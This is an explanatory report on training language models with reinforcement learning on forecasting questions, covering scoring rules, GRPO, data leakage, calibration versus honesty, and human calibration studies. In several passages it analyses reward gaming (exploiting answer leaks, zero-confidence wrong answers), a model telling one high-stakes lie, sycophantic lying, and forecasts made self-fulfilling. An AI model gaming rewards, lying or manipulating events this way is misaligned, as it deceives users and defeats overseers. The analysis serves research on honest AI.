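# Does training language models on forecasting questions make them better calibrated and better at reasoning in general?

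## What is forecasting training, and what would count as transfer?

Forecasting training is further training of a language model on questions about real events whose outcomes the trainers know but the model does not. The model writes an answer and a probability, a program scores both against the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The immediate aim is to improve the model's forecasts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that, at a large enough scale, this training may also improve how a model reasons under uncertainty, looks for information and revises its estimates. That would be transfer, which in psychology and machine learning means that practice on one task changes performance on another.

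AI systems already forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Chance easily explains a gap that small (p = 0.935), and in the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* placed several systems level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, but Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the human forecasts are two years old and cover different questions. Most of the leading systems are specialised, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about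 six months behind. Many of the leading systems also combine several models with search tools, so we cannot tell from their rankings how much training on past questions contributed.

### How a past event becomes a future one

Developers train a language model on text that ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights contain no information about later events, so a model whose text ends in mid-2024 has to forecast the winner of a November 2024 election even though the result is now public. Trainers can therefore collect resolved questions, whose outcomes are already known, and run many thousands of forecasts and corrections within days.

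The arrangement works only if no information from after the cutoff reaches the model, and even the cutoff is hard to determine. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) caution in *ForecastBench* that stated cutoffs may be inaccurate and that later rounds of training may add newer knowledge. The Qwen3 models that Chandak and colleagues trained have no official cutoff. When the team asked the models for one, they gave inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The team accepted some uncertainty about the training questions, which ran up to April 2025, but tested only on events from May to August 2025, after the developer had released the weights.

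The wording of a question can also reveal the outcome. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles that reported the outcome, and over 40% of the questions that survived the first selection contained the answer word for word. Another model then rewrote the passages that gave it away. Without any such repairs, training made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it had learned to pick the answer out of the wording. Articles supplied as evidence can reveal the outcome too, so the team used only those published at least a month before the question resolved. Leaks make scores unreliable, and they also limit transfer, because a model that earns its reward by spotting giveaways gets little practice at weighing evidence and so learns little that is useful for other tasks.

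### One training step

The usual method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward that depends only on how well its final response did, not on the reasoning that led to it. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

Take one of the questions that Chandak and colleagues generated, which asked for the name of the politician whom Ukraine's parliament would approve as prime minister in mid-July 2025. The prompt holds the question, some background and up to five excerpts from earlier news. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a name and a probability. It does this several times for the same prompt, eight times in this case, and because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Another language model checks whether each name matches the real outcome, Yulia Svyrydenko. A formula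 then turns the stated probability, q, into a reward. Under the Brier reward, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q², so that zero confidence always earns zero. An invented group of four attempts shows the arithmetic:

| Answer | Stated probability | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svyrydenko (right) | 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.76 |
| Svyrydenko (right) | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.44 |
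| Shmyhal (wrong) | 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| Shmyhal (wrong) | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.84 |

The last column determines the update. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. That text includes the reasoning as well as the final number. This is one reason to expect effects beyond forecasting, since the same weights produce the model's reasoning about a chemistry problem or a legal question.

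Any single outcome involves luck. In the table, a forecast of 0.8 scores better than one of 0.4 because Svyrydenko did get the post, even if the evidence in the articles justified no more than 0.4. The losses from habitual overconfidence outweigh the gains only over many questions. Yes/no questions are especially noisy because bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained mostly on free-form questions, for which the model must supply the answer itself.

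Their records of individual questions kept out of training show that the reward can rise either because the model finds the right answer or because it becomes less confident in a wrong one. One question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitors. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem with a confidence of 0.95, for a reward of −0.90. After 400 steps it gave the same name at 0.7 (−0.49), and after 800 steps it gave the right one, Marco Rubio, also at 0.7 (+0.91). On a question about which country would face a new 25% US tariff, the model never found the right answer, India, but its reward rose as its confidence fell. It went from South Korea at 0.85 (−0.72) to South Korea at 0.6 (−0.36) to a wrong answer at 0.3 (−0.09).

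*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop with only yes/no questions. The model being trained saw only text dated before the prediction. A separate model, kept fixed during training, used later news to determine what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The trained model made four attempts per question, each scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome (the log score). A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not occur scores ln(0.01), or about −4.6, so the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier reward does.

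### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, however high or low that confidence is overall. A model can have either without the other, and the standard measures differ in which of the two they reflect.

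Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N the total, acc(b) the share that are right and conf(b) the average confidence. Lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the right one carries more confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. It responds to both properties, and lower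 is better. (Confusingly, Chandak and colleagues use the name "Brier score" for the Brier reward, in which higher is better.)

Suppose two forecasters face the same 100 events, of which 40 happen. Forecaster A gives every event a probability of 0.4. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 happen.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
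| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Forecaster B | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

A is perfectly calibrated because 40% of the events happen, and its Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. B's forecasts are 0.2 too high on the likely half and exactly right on the unlikely half, so its ECE is 0.10. Its Brier score is 0.25 on the likely half and 0.09 on the unlikely half, or 0.17 overall. B is worse calibrated but far more useful. Someone who can prepare for only 50 of the events can't use A to choose them, while B's likely half contains 35 of the 40 that happen.

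B's fault is easily repaired by replacing every 0.9 with 0.7, which lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.15. The AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on the order of the confidences, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out. No such replacement can help A, who gives every event the same number. So when a model's ECE falls after training, the cause may simply be that it now gives every answer a lower confidence.

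### Why the Brier reward favours the true probability

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The Brier reward is 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², with probability p, and −q² with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q²

The slope of this expression in q is 2p − 2q, which is positive below q = p and negative above it, so the expected reward peaks at q = p. The expression also equals p² − (q − p)², so a misstatement in either direction lowers the expected reward by the square of its size. This makes the reward a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting the probability it believes. The peak expected reward, p², grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove both properties in *Beyond Binary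 Rewards*, where they write the same reward as one point for a right answer minus the squared gap between q and the outcome.

Without that point for a right answer, a model could game free-form questions by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, which brings the squared gap to its minimum of zero. The log score can be gamed this way even with the extra point. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states 0.3, the expected log score is −0.61. The point for accuracy adds 0.3 on average, but the total of −0.31 is still worse than the zero the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer. On yes/no questions, the event is fixed and the model supplies only the probability, so Turtel and colleagues could use the log score safely.

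A reward for accuracy alone gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so its expected value is p, the probability that the answer is right. The reward doesn't depend on the stated probability q, so a model has no incentive to state 0.01 rather than 0.99, or the reverse. A guess also never earns less than "I do not know", because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on accuracy alone, its average Brier reward on their validation questions was negative, which is worse than it would have received by stating zero confidence in every answer.

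The Brier reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. If the model raises its chance of a right answer, p, from 5% to 10% and reports it truthfully, its expected reward rises only from 0.0025 to 0.01. In the same comparison, a model trained on the Brier reward alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues then added a point for each correct answer. This makes the expected reward p + 2pq − q², which is still highest when the reported probability, q, equals p. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples as the model made low-confidence guesses instead.

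### Four levels of transfer

The nearest kind of transfer is to **new forecasting questions**. A fair test uses events later than those in training, preferably with questions from another source, and compares the trained model with an untrained copy that has the same articles in its prompt. The measures are the Brier score, ECE and AUROC. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on later ones, including 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. Always answering 0.5 on yes/no questions gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model did barely better than that. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, so repeated sampling does not explain the gain.

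Transfer to **new question formats** is a little more distant. A model trained to answer with names may not be good at assigning probabilities to yes/no questions. The clean test is to train one copy of the model only on free-form questions and another only on yes/no questions, with equal amounts of data, and score each on both formats. The two formats need separate baselines, because the natural reference is a constant 0.5 for yes/no questions and zero confidence for the free-form Brier reward. Gains on new questions and new formats both count as transfer within forecasting.

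The first test of transfer beyond forecasting is **calibration on tasks that do not concern the future**. Chandak and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and two reasoning benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The model states its confidence in each answer, and the experimenter compares its calibration before and after training. ECE alone can mislead. For example, a model that gets 10% of a hard test right and states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer has an ECE of 0.7. If training lowers every stated confidence to 0.1, the ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 and a user still cannot tell which answers to trust. The test therefore needs to measure AUROC and accuracy as well as ECE. It also needs a comparison model trained with the same reward on ordinary questions, as Damani and colleagues trained theirs, because a gain might come from the scoring rule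 rather than from forecasting.

The most demanding level is **better answers or better reasoning** on such tasks. The obvious measure is accuracy, with both models given the same prompts, the same limit on reasoning text and the same number of attempts. The test also needs enough questions. With 200 questions and accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point rise could easily be chance. A model may also weigh evidence better but still arrive at the same answers, in which case its accuracy would not change. Problems with a known correct probability can reveal this kind of improvement. The experimenter supplies base rates and evidence, calculates the correct probability, and checks how close the model comes. Another test is consistency, for instance whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation sum to 1. A model that assigns 0.4 to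 everything fails this test, even if it is well calibrated on a particular set of questions.

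## Why has forecasting been proposed as training for honest AI?

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. But people sometimes prefer a false answer, so this training can teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Forecasting doesn't need raters to judge the answers, because forecasts can be checked against later events.

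### Who has proposed it, and what they promise

Levy makes the most direct case in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that forecasting would supply a reward signal for what is "actually true". Developers currently lack one, he says, so they can improve a model's answers only by moving them closer to expert opinion or to what users like. Levy also expects a system that only answers questions with probabilities to be safer than an agent, which takes actions of its own.

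Other researchers expect forecasting training to improve reasoning, but don't claim it would make models more honest. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) want developers to mix forecasting questions into general training, so that models estimate probabilities while doing other tasks. If a firm asked whether to adopt a new technology, such a model would estimate the chances that the technology succeeds, that competitors respond and that regulators change the rules. Current models give generic advice instead. An AI system that plans experiments could estimate each one's chance of working before anyone pays for it.

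Chandak and colleagues hope for better reasoning at scale, and they report that calibration learned from forecasting carries over to ordinary benchmarks. Turtel and colleagues claim only more accurate and better calibrated forecasts. All four of them work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating forecasting data, so they have a commercial interest in the method. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* recommends producing large amounts of forecasting data as one way to make AI systems better at finding out what is true.

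*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed proposal for an honest predictor, a design called Scientist AI. It would convert ordinary text into statements of the form "this author claimed X" and train a model to estimate how likely X itself is, given all the claims and observations in the data. Wiblin, in a summary of a podcast episode with Bengio, describes the aim as modelling what is true instead of what people would say or rate highly. Forecasting would be one use of the finished system, not the way to train it. The paper lists what the text conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

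### The argument

Together, these proposals give five reasons to train models on forecasting. Forecasts are scored against what happened, so a model gains nothing by flattering a rater. The events happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it has to reason from evidence instead of recalling the answers. Many of the outcomes were uncertain to everyone beforehand, so the best answer is often a probability such as 30% or 60%, whereas an answer to a maths problem is right or wrong. Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximises its expected reward by stating the probability it actually assigns. New questions can also be written from the news every day. The hope is that, with enough practice, a model would learn to state what it believes on any subject, with as much confidence as the evidence supports.

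Each of these claims is partly true, and each has a known weakness.

### Who decides what happened?

An outside label matters because developers can't read a model's beliefs and so can't reward honesty directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an indirect method, which is to reward true answers. A model's best policy is then to give the answer it believes is most likely to be true. This method fails when the people who check the answers make mistakes, because the best policy may then be to give the answers they will accept.

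Forecasting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to write the question and determine the outcome. Usually a language model does both by reading the news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% for one such system. Turtel and colleagues reply that the model that determines their outcomes never sees the forecasts, so the forecasting model can't influence its decisions, and errors in the outcomes are only noise.

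Noise still changes which answer scores best. If the resolver mislabels 5% of events that happened and 5% of those that didn't, it will record events with a 99% chance as having happened 94.1% of the time, so a forecast of 94.1% will score best. Consistent errors would do more harm. For example, a model whose resolver always trusted government press releases would learn to predict the content of those releases instead of actual events.

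Levy's plan for training models to give advice still relies on human judgement. Most requests for advice have no outcome that a program can look up, so he suggests rewarding a model for predicting either the future consensus or what users would have been happy with after following its advice. His later training data included personal questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" People judge advice better once they have seen the results, but they can still be content with bad advice that happened to work out, and they may never learn that another choice would have been better.

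### Could the model already know the answer?

A model may contain information about an event even when its answers indicate that it doesn't. When Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it reported no knowledge of one, in line with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model before asking that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

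Search tools can also leak information from after the cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. They still got pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The fact that a question has already resolved can also reveal its answer. For example, one question from 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being scored in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no.

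Training on one question can also leak the answer to another. After a model is trained on who won an election, its weights contain a clue to who won the primaries. Trainers can avoid this by asking the questions in date order, but then the model has always just learned about the preceding events, so it practices only short-range forecasts.

Like the giveaways in Chandak and colleagues' unrepaired questions, these leaks let a model earn its reward without weighing evidence. In Levy's experience, training on the prices of busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, quickly improves forecasts on those questions but carries over poorly to others. He suspects a less obvious shortcut, in which the model learns to look up other people's forecasts because busy markets attract a lot of online commentary. If he is right, this training rewards repeating the consensus, which is what he wanted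 forecasting to replace.

The usual remedy is to control what the model can read. Levy built what he calls a "cached internet", search and browsing tools that return only material from before the question's date, such as old versions of Wikipedia articles and archived web pages. One way Lee and colleagues suggest using events from before the cutoff is to ask about comparisons that models rarely memorise, such as which of two research ideas did better on a benchmark. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained a model on 7,000 such pairs. It picked the better idea in 77% of pairs from after its cutoff.

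They also suggest having a language model invent alternative histories. For example, it could write news reports of a failed rocket launch when the real one succeeded, and the model being trained would forecast the launch from those reports. The trained model then can't succeed by remembering the real outcome, but the answer it is scored against comes from a language model rather than from real events.

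### Learning from a single outcome

Lee and colleagues think forecasting is unusually easy to game because single outcomes are noisy, so an overconfident forecast can score well by luck. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer on a hard maths problem, but a model that moves its forecasts towards 0% or 100% will often get a higher reward without any better evidence. Training then does little to encourage careful search and reasoning.

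In his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise in a simulation. He took school-level maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. He then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways. The first rewarded the model for getting close to the true answer, as if trainers knew the real probability of every event. The second replaced the true answer with a randomly drawn target of 100 or 0, to imitate learning from what happened. If the answer was 40, the target was 100 in 40% of draws and 0 in the rest. The third rewarded the model only for using the right format. Levy then checked how often each model gave the original answer.

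| What the reward was based on | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| True probability | about 0.75 |
| One random outcome per problem | about 0.65 |
| Format only | about 0.675 |

The figure for random outcomes is an average over several runs of 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.025, so training on true probabilities did better by about four standard deviations. Levy concluded that random outcomes were usually worse than no information, but the evidence for that is much weaker, because they did only one standard deviation worse than format-only training. Luck also mattered a great deal, since one of his first two runs with random outcomes ended close to the model trained on true probabilities and the other close to the model trained on format.

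The thesis reports a similar failure on real events. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, they ended up answering 50% to every question. He had more success when he trained them to predict market prices instead. On a score that measures agreement with the market rather than with what later happened, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored −0.62.

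In a note of October 2026, Levy says that a flaw in the training method weakens all his results on learning from outcomes. Standard GRPO, after subtracting the group's average reward, also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model makes two attempts, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward is minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The table follows the attempt that said 0.8:

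| | Event happens (70%) | It does not (30%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, neither attempt has an advantage, which is correct because both are equally far from 0.7. With it, a small gain and a large loss count the same, so training favours the higher forecast on average. The same would happen with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.9 and 0.99. Training therefore pushes the forecast for any event that is more likely than not towards certainty, and the scoring rule is no longer proper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, also finds that the division can distort the probability a model learns to report. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Turtel and colleagues found that standard GRPO produced extreme overconfidence,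 gibberish and sometimes a complete collapse of training.

The flaw would have hurt Levy's simulation in only one of its three conditions. When the target is always 40, dividing by the standard deviation leaves 40 as the best answer. When the target is 0 in most draws and 100 in the others, the division pulls the model towards 0. So the algorithm may have caused some of the damage that Levy blamed on noise, and only repeating the simulation without the division could show how much. Chandak and colleagues left the division out, as did Turtel and colleagues in their 2026 paper.

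Levy has since changed his mind about training on real outcomes. In the forum post he compares forecasting to how language models first learn, by predicting the next word of a text. A model sometimes loses reward for an excellent prediction because the writer made a typo, but these accidents average out over many examples, especially if trainers make the updates smaller as training goes on. He trained DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger open model, on real outcomes, with the division removed and the cached internet in place. By his account it clearly beat large closed models on 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

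Averaging outcomes works better when there are more similar events. Suppose a kind of event has a true chance of 30%, and market prices for it are consistently five points off. A single outcome is always 30 or 70 points off, so it is a much worse guide than the market. The average of 100 outcomes has a standard error of 4.6 points, which makes it about as good as the market, and averages of more outcomes are better. Lee and colleagues make this argument more generally and recommend market prices for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones. US presidential elections, for example, happen only once every four years, which is too rarely to provide 100 comparable outcomes. But a model trained only on prices would struggle to become more accurate than the market.

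### Bold bets

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating their beliefs accurately only if they want the best expected score. A forecaster who wants to come first can do better by overstating their confidence. Suppose twenty people answer 100 questions about US policy, and every answer depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. Nineteen of them answer 50% to every question and get a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. The twentieth assumes that one party will win and answers every question with certainty, which gives either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The twentieth's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the others', but this person comes first half the time. The other nineteen tie for first the rest of the time.

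Contests can lead forecasters to answer strategically. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of one in 2022, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They point out that a benchmark can have the same effect on language models. If developers test many models on questions that all depend on a few big events, the top scorer is likely to be one that happened to be overconfident in the right direction.

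Forecasting training doesn't create this incentive, because each update depends on how far a forecast's score is above or below the group's average, not on whether it came first. The danger comes when a developer compares several trained versions and releases the one with the highest score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since a lucky bet on one election won't help with the next. They also doubt that current models gamble in this coordinated way, because the models' forecasts on related questions are too inconsistent.

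### Do the questions ever run out?

News articles are a large source of forecasting questions. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to write about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and about 52,000 of the questions passed the checks. Lee and colleagues expect that economic databases, public health statistics and research papers could supply many more.

There is less to learn from forecasting questions than their number suggests. Hundreds of economic indicators may all rise because of the same boom, and a model trained on them could do badly in the next recession. News coverage is also skewed toward things that happened. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so a program that writes questions from later articles is unlikely to produce one about the company's third-quarter revenue that year, although a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have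 been asked about it (the correct answer, as Paleka and colleagues note, is zero). Each new model also has a later training cutoff, so the events in some old questions now fall before it, and although new questions can always be written, they become available only as fast as events happen.

Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, doubts that there will be enough data to train on. He also fears that advanced AI systems will be overconfident about the safety of the technology they build, and that good forecasters may still be poorly calibrated about their own work. More data of the same kind would not address this second worry. An election is uncertain because voters haven't decided yet, but a proof that a model has just written is already valid or invalid, and the only uncertainty is whether the model made a mistake. Trainers could reduce the problem with questions about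 the model's own output, such as whether a program will still pass its tests after the model changes it.

### Calibration is not honesty

Calibration doesn't measure honesty, which is whether a model says what it believes. Evans and colleagues list the two as separate properties in *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on standards for AI systems that don't lie, and suggest that evaluators test for both.

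A forum post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary chatbot in the time of Copernicus. A clergyman asks it whether the Earth goes round the Sun. One version reasons that the theory is probably correct but that the clergyman would be angry to hear it, so it answers that the theory is false. Another trusts the Pope's announcements and gives the same answer. The first is lying and the second is honestly mistaken, but a score that depends only on the answer, as in forecasting training, penalises both equally. A third version trusts astronomical observations over the Pope and says that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations. Forecasting training is meant to produce this third kind of reasoning, and may well do so where outcomes are available.

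Average scores also hide rare lies. *Truthful AI* describes the danger of a system that wins people's trust by being truthful and accurate, then tells a single lie when the stakes are high. If a model believes that an event has a 90% chance but states 1%, its expected Brier reward on that question falls by 0.79, the square of the difference between the two probabilities. Averaged over 10,000 questions, the loss is less than 0.0001 per question, which no test of calibration would detect. Training penalises the lie only if that question, or one that the model treats in the same way, is scored.

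The reward for forecasting doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so a model could give a good probability along with misleading reasons. Lee and colleagues propose also rewarding sound reasoning, as scored by a judge model that learns from experts' preferences. That would bring back the human ratings that forecasting was supposed to replace. A well-calibrated probability also doesn't show that the model has stated everything it knows. Sarfati and colleagues compare stated probabilities with estimates that a probe, a small classifier, reads from the model's internal activations.

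Forecasts about the distant future can't be scored for years. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a chain in which the reward for an early forecast depends partly on the model's own forecast at the next step, and so on until the event resolves. If the later forecasts are honest estimates, the earlier ones should be too. A bias that the model predicts its later copies will share, such as optimism, could build up along the chain, but Redwood Research expects actual training on such chains to correct it quickly.

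The hardest case for the scoring rule is a forecast that changes the outcome. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose prediction of a recession frightens investors and so helps cause one. As an extreme case, suppose the chance of a bank run always equals the latest published forecast. Any forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but a forecast of q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A model that maximises its score would therefore announce either that the run is certain or that it is impossible. Either forecast would prove correct, so the model could cause the run without ever stating a false probability.

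Bengio and colleagues build their definition of honesty around this problem. An honest predictor must be "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so its answers can't depend on the effects they will have. They forbid any training signal based on the consequences of the model's published predictions. If publishing any of several forecasts would make it come true, separate code that people can inspect chooses among them. They admit that a model might still hold beliefs it can't put into words, so their approach doesn't fully solve the problem of finding out what a model knows.

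Training on resolved questions avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, because a forecast can't change an event that is already over. The risk returns when a model trains on live questions, as in FutureWorld, a system described in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026). There, a model forecasts open questions and receives its reward once they resolve. If people acted on those forecasts in the meantime, the model could earn reward for influencing events as well as for predicting them.

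## Does calibration practice transfer between subjects in people?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have trained people to state probabilities that match how often they are right. Most people improve quickly, but at best part of the improvement carries over to other tasks, and much of it seems to come from a habit of stating lower probabilities.

### What people learn from feedback

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known experiment. In each of 11 sessions, volunteers answered 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and stated the probability that each of their choices was right. According to *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), after every session each volunteer received several scores and a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy, then discussed the results with an experimenter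 for five to ten minutes.

Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several other tasks that required probabilities, but not at all to two others.

People may learn so fast because they are making a simple correction. Suppose someone is right only 75% of the time when they feel 90% sure. After seeing this on one graph, they can start saying 75% in those cases. That fixes their calibration on such questions but doesn't improve their discrimination, which is their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On an easier test, where they are right 95% of the time when they feel 90% sure, the correction would make them underconfident by 20 points. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest in *Reasons for Confidence* that the trainees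 probably learned simple adjustments to their numbers.

A follow-up supports this explanation. In *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their trainees three months to a year after the training. One of the 500 questions was whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people. Twelve untrained people took the same test, as did eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

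| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration score (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The calibration score resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. By this measure, the trainees' error was still less than half the untrained group's. Untrained people said they were 100% sure of 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right, while trainees said so for about 10% and got 96% of those right.

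But the trainees were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Across all three groups, people got 81.4% of the easier half right and 57.8% of the harder half, so an ideal forecaster's average confidence would be almost 24 points higher on the easier half. The sensitivity of 0.30 means that the trainees' confidence rose only about 30% as much as their accuracy, or roughly 7 points. The untrained group's sensitivity was about the same.

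Lichtenstein and Fischhoff conclude that the trainees may have been lucky with the difficulty of the test. They estimate that the trainees' confidence would match their accuracy on a test where they got about 63% right. The trainees actually got 67% right, which was close to that figure and to their score in the last round of training. Untrained people's confidence would match their accuracy at about 78% right, so on an easier test they could have looked better calibrated than the trainees. Unlike most people, all eight researchers were underconfident, apparently because they were so determined to avoid overconfidence.

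Lichtenstein later became more doubtful about training people to be calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) write that such efforts "may be misplaced". One of their points is that, without feedback on outcomes, forecasters should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. If the events are related, a single surprise can make many sensible forecasts wrong at once.

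Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination improve together. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each artwork came from the later of two periods. One group then got a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, mostly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third got no training.

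On hard slides, the calibration feedback reduced overconfidence from 18.8 points to 10.6, while the untrained group's overconfidence fell from 18.8 to 16.8. The feedback didn't improve discrimination. The art lecture raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 71% and clearly improved discrimination, but overconfidence stayed at about 18 points. On easy slides, the lecture increased students' overconfidence from 4 points to 11, as their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Knowing the subject and judging how far to trust that knowledge were separate skills in this study.

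### From general knowledge to a profession

If calibration were a general skill, a company could train all its staff on trivia instead of designing a course for each profession. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), Babadimas, Boras and colleagues tested this idea on 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. The participants answered numerical questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, with a range they were 80% sure contained the true value. Twenty-five received written feedback on their results and advice to give wider ranges, and the other 29 received neither.

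Before the feedback, the trained group's ranges contained the true answer only 42% of the time. Afterwards, they contained it 59% of the time on new general-knowledge questions, still well short of 80%, and about 50% of the time on questions about petroleum engineering. The rise from 42% to 50% is not good evidence of transfer, because the untrained group did almost the same on the petroleum questions without feedback.

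However, the experiment could have missed a real effect because it was small and because 72% of the untrained group had already learned about calibration elsewhere, compared with 40% of the trained group. After two people failed a quiz on the feedback, the experimenters also moved them into the untrained group.

Babadimas and colleagues suspect people didn't recognise that a lesson from trivia also applied to engineering. They point to older experiments by Adams and Adams, who trained people on several tasks and found moderate transfer to another one. Practising varied tasks may help people see what the tasks have in common. They also discuss a study by Bornstein and Zickafoose, in which training on general knowledge made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories but didn't improve their calibration or discrimination more broadly.

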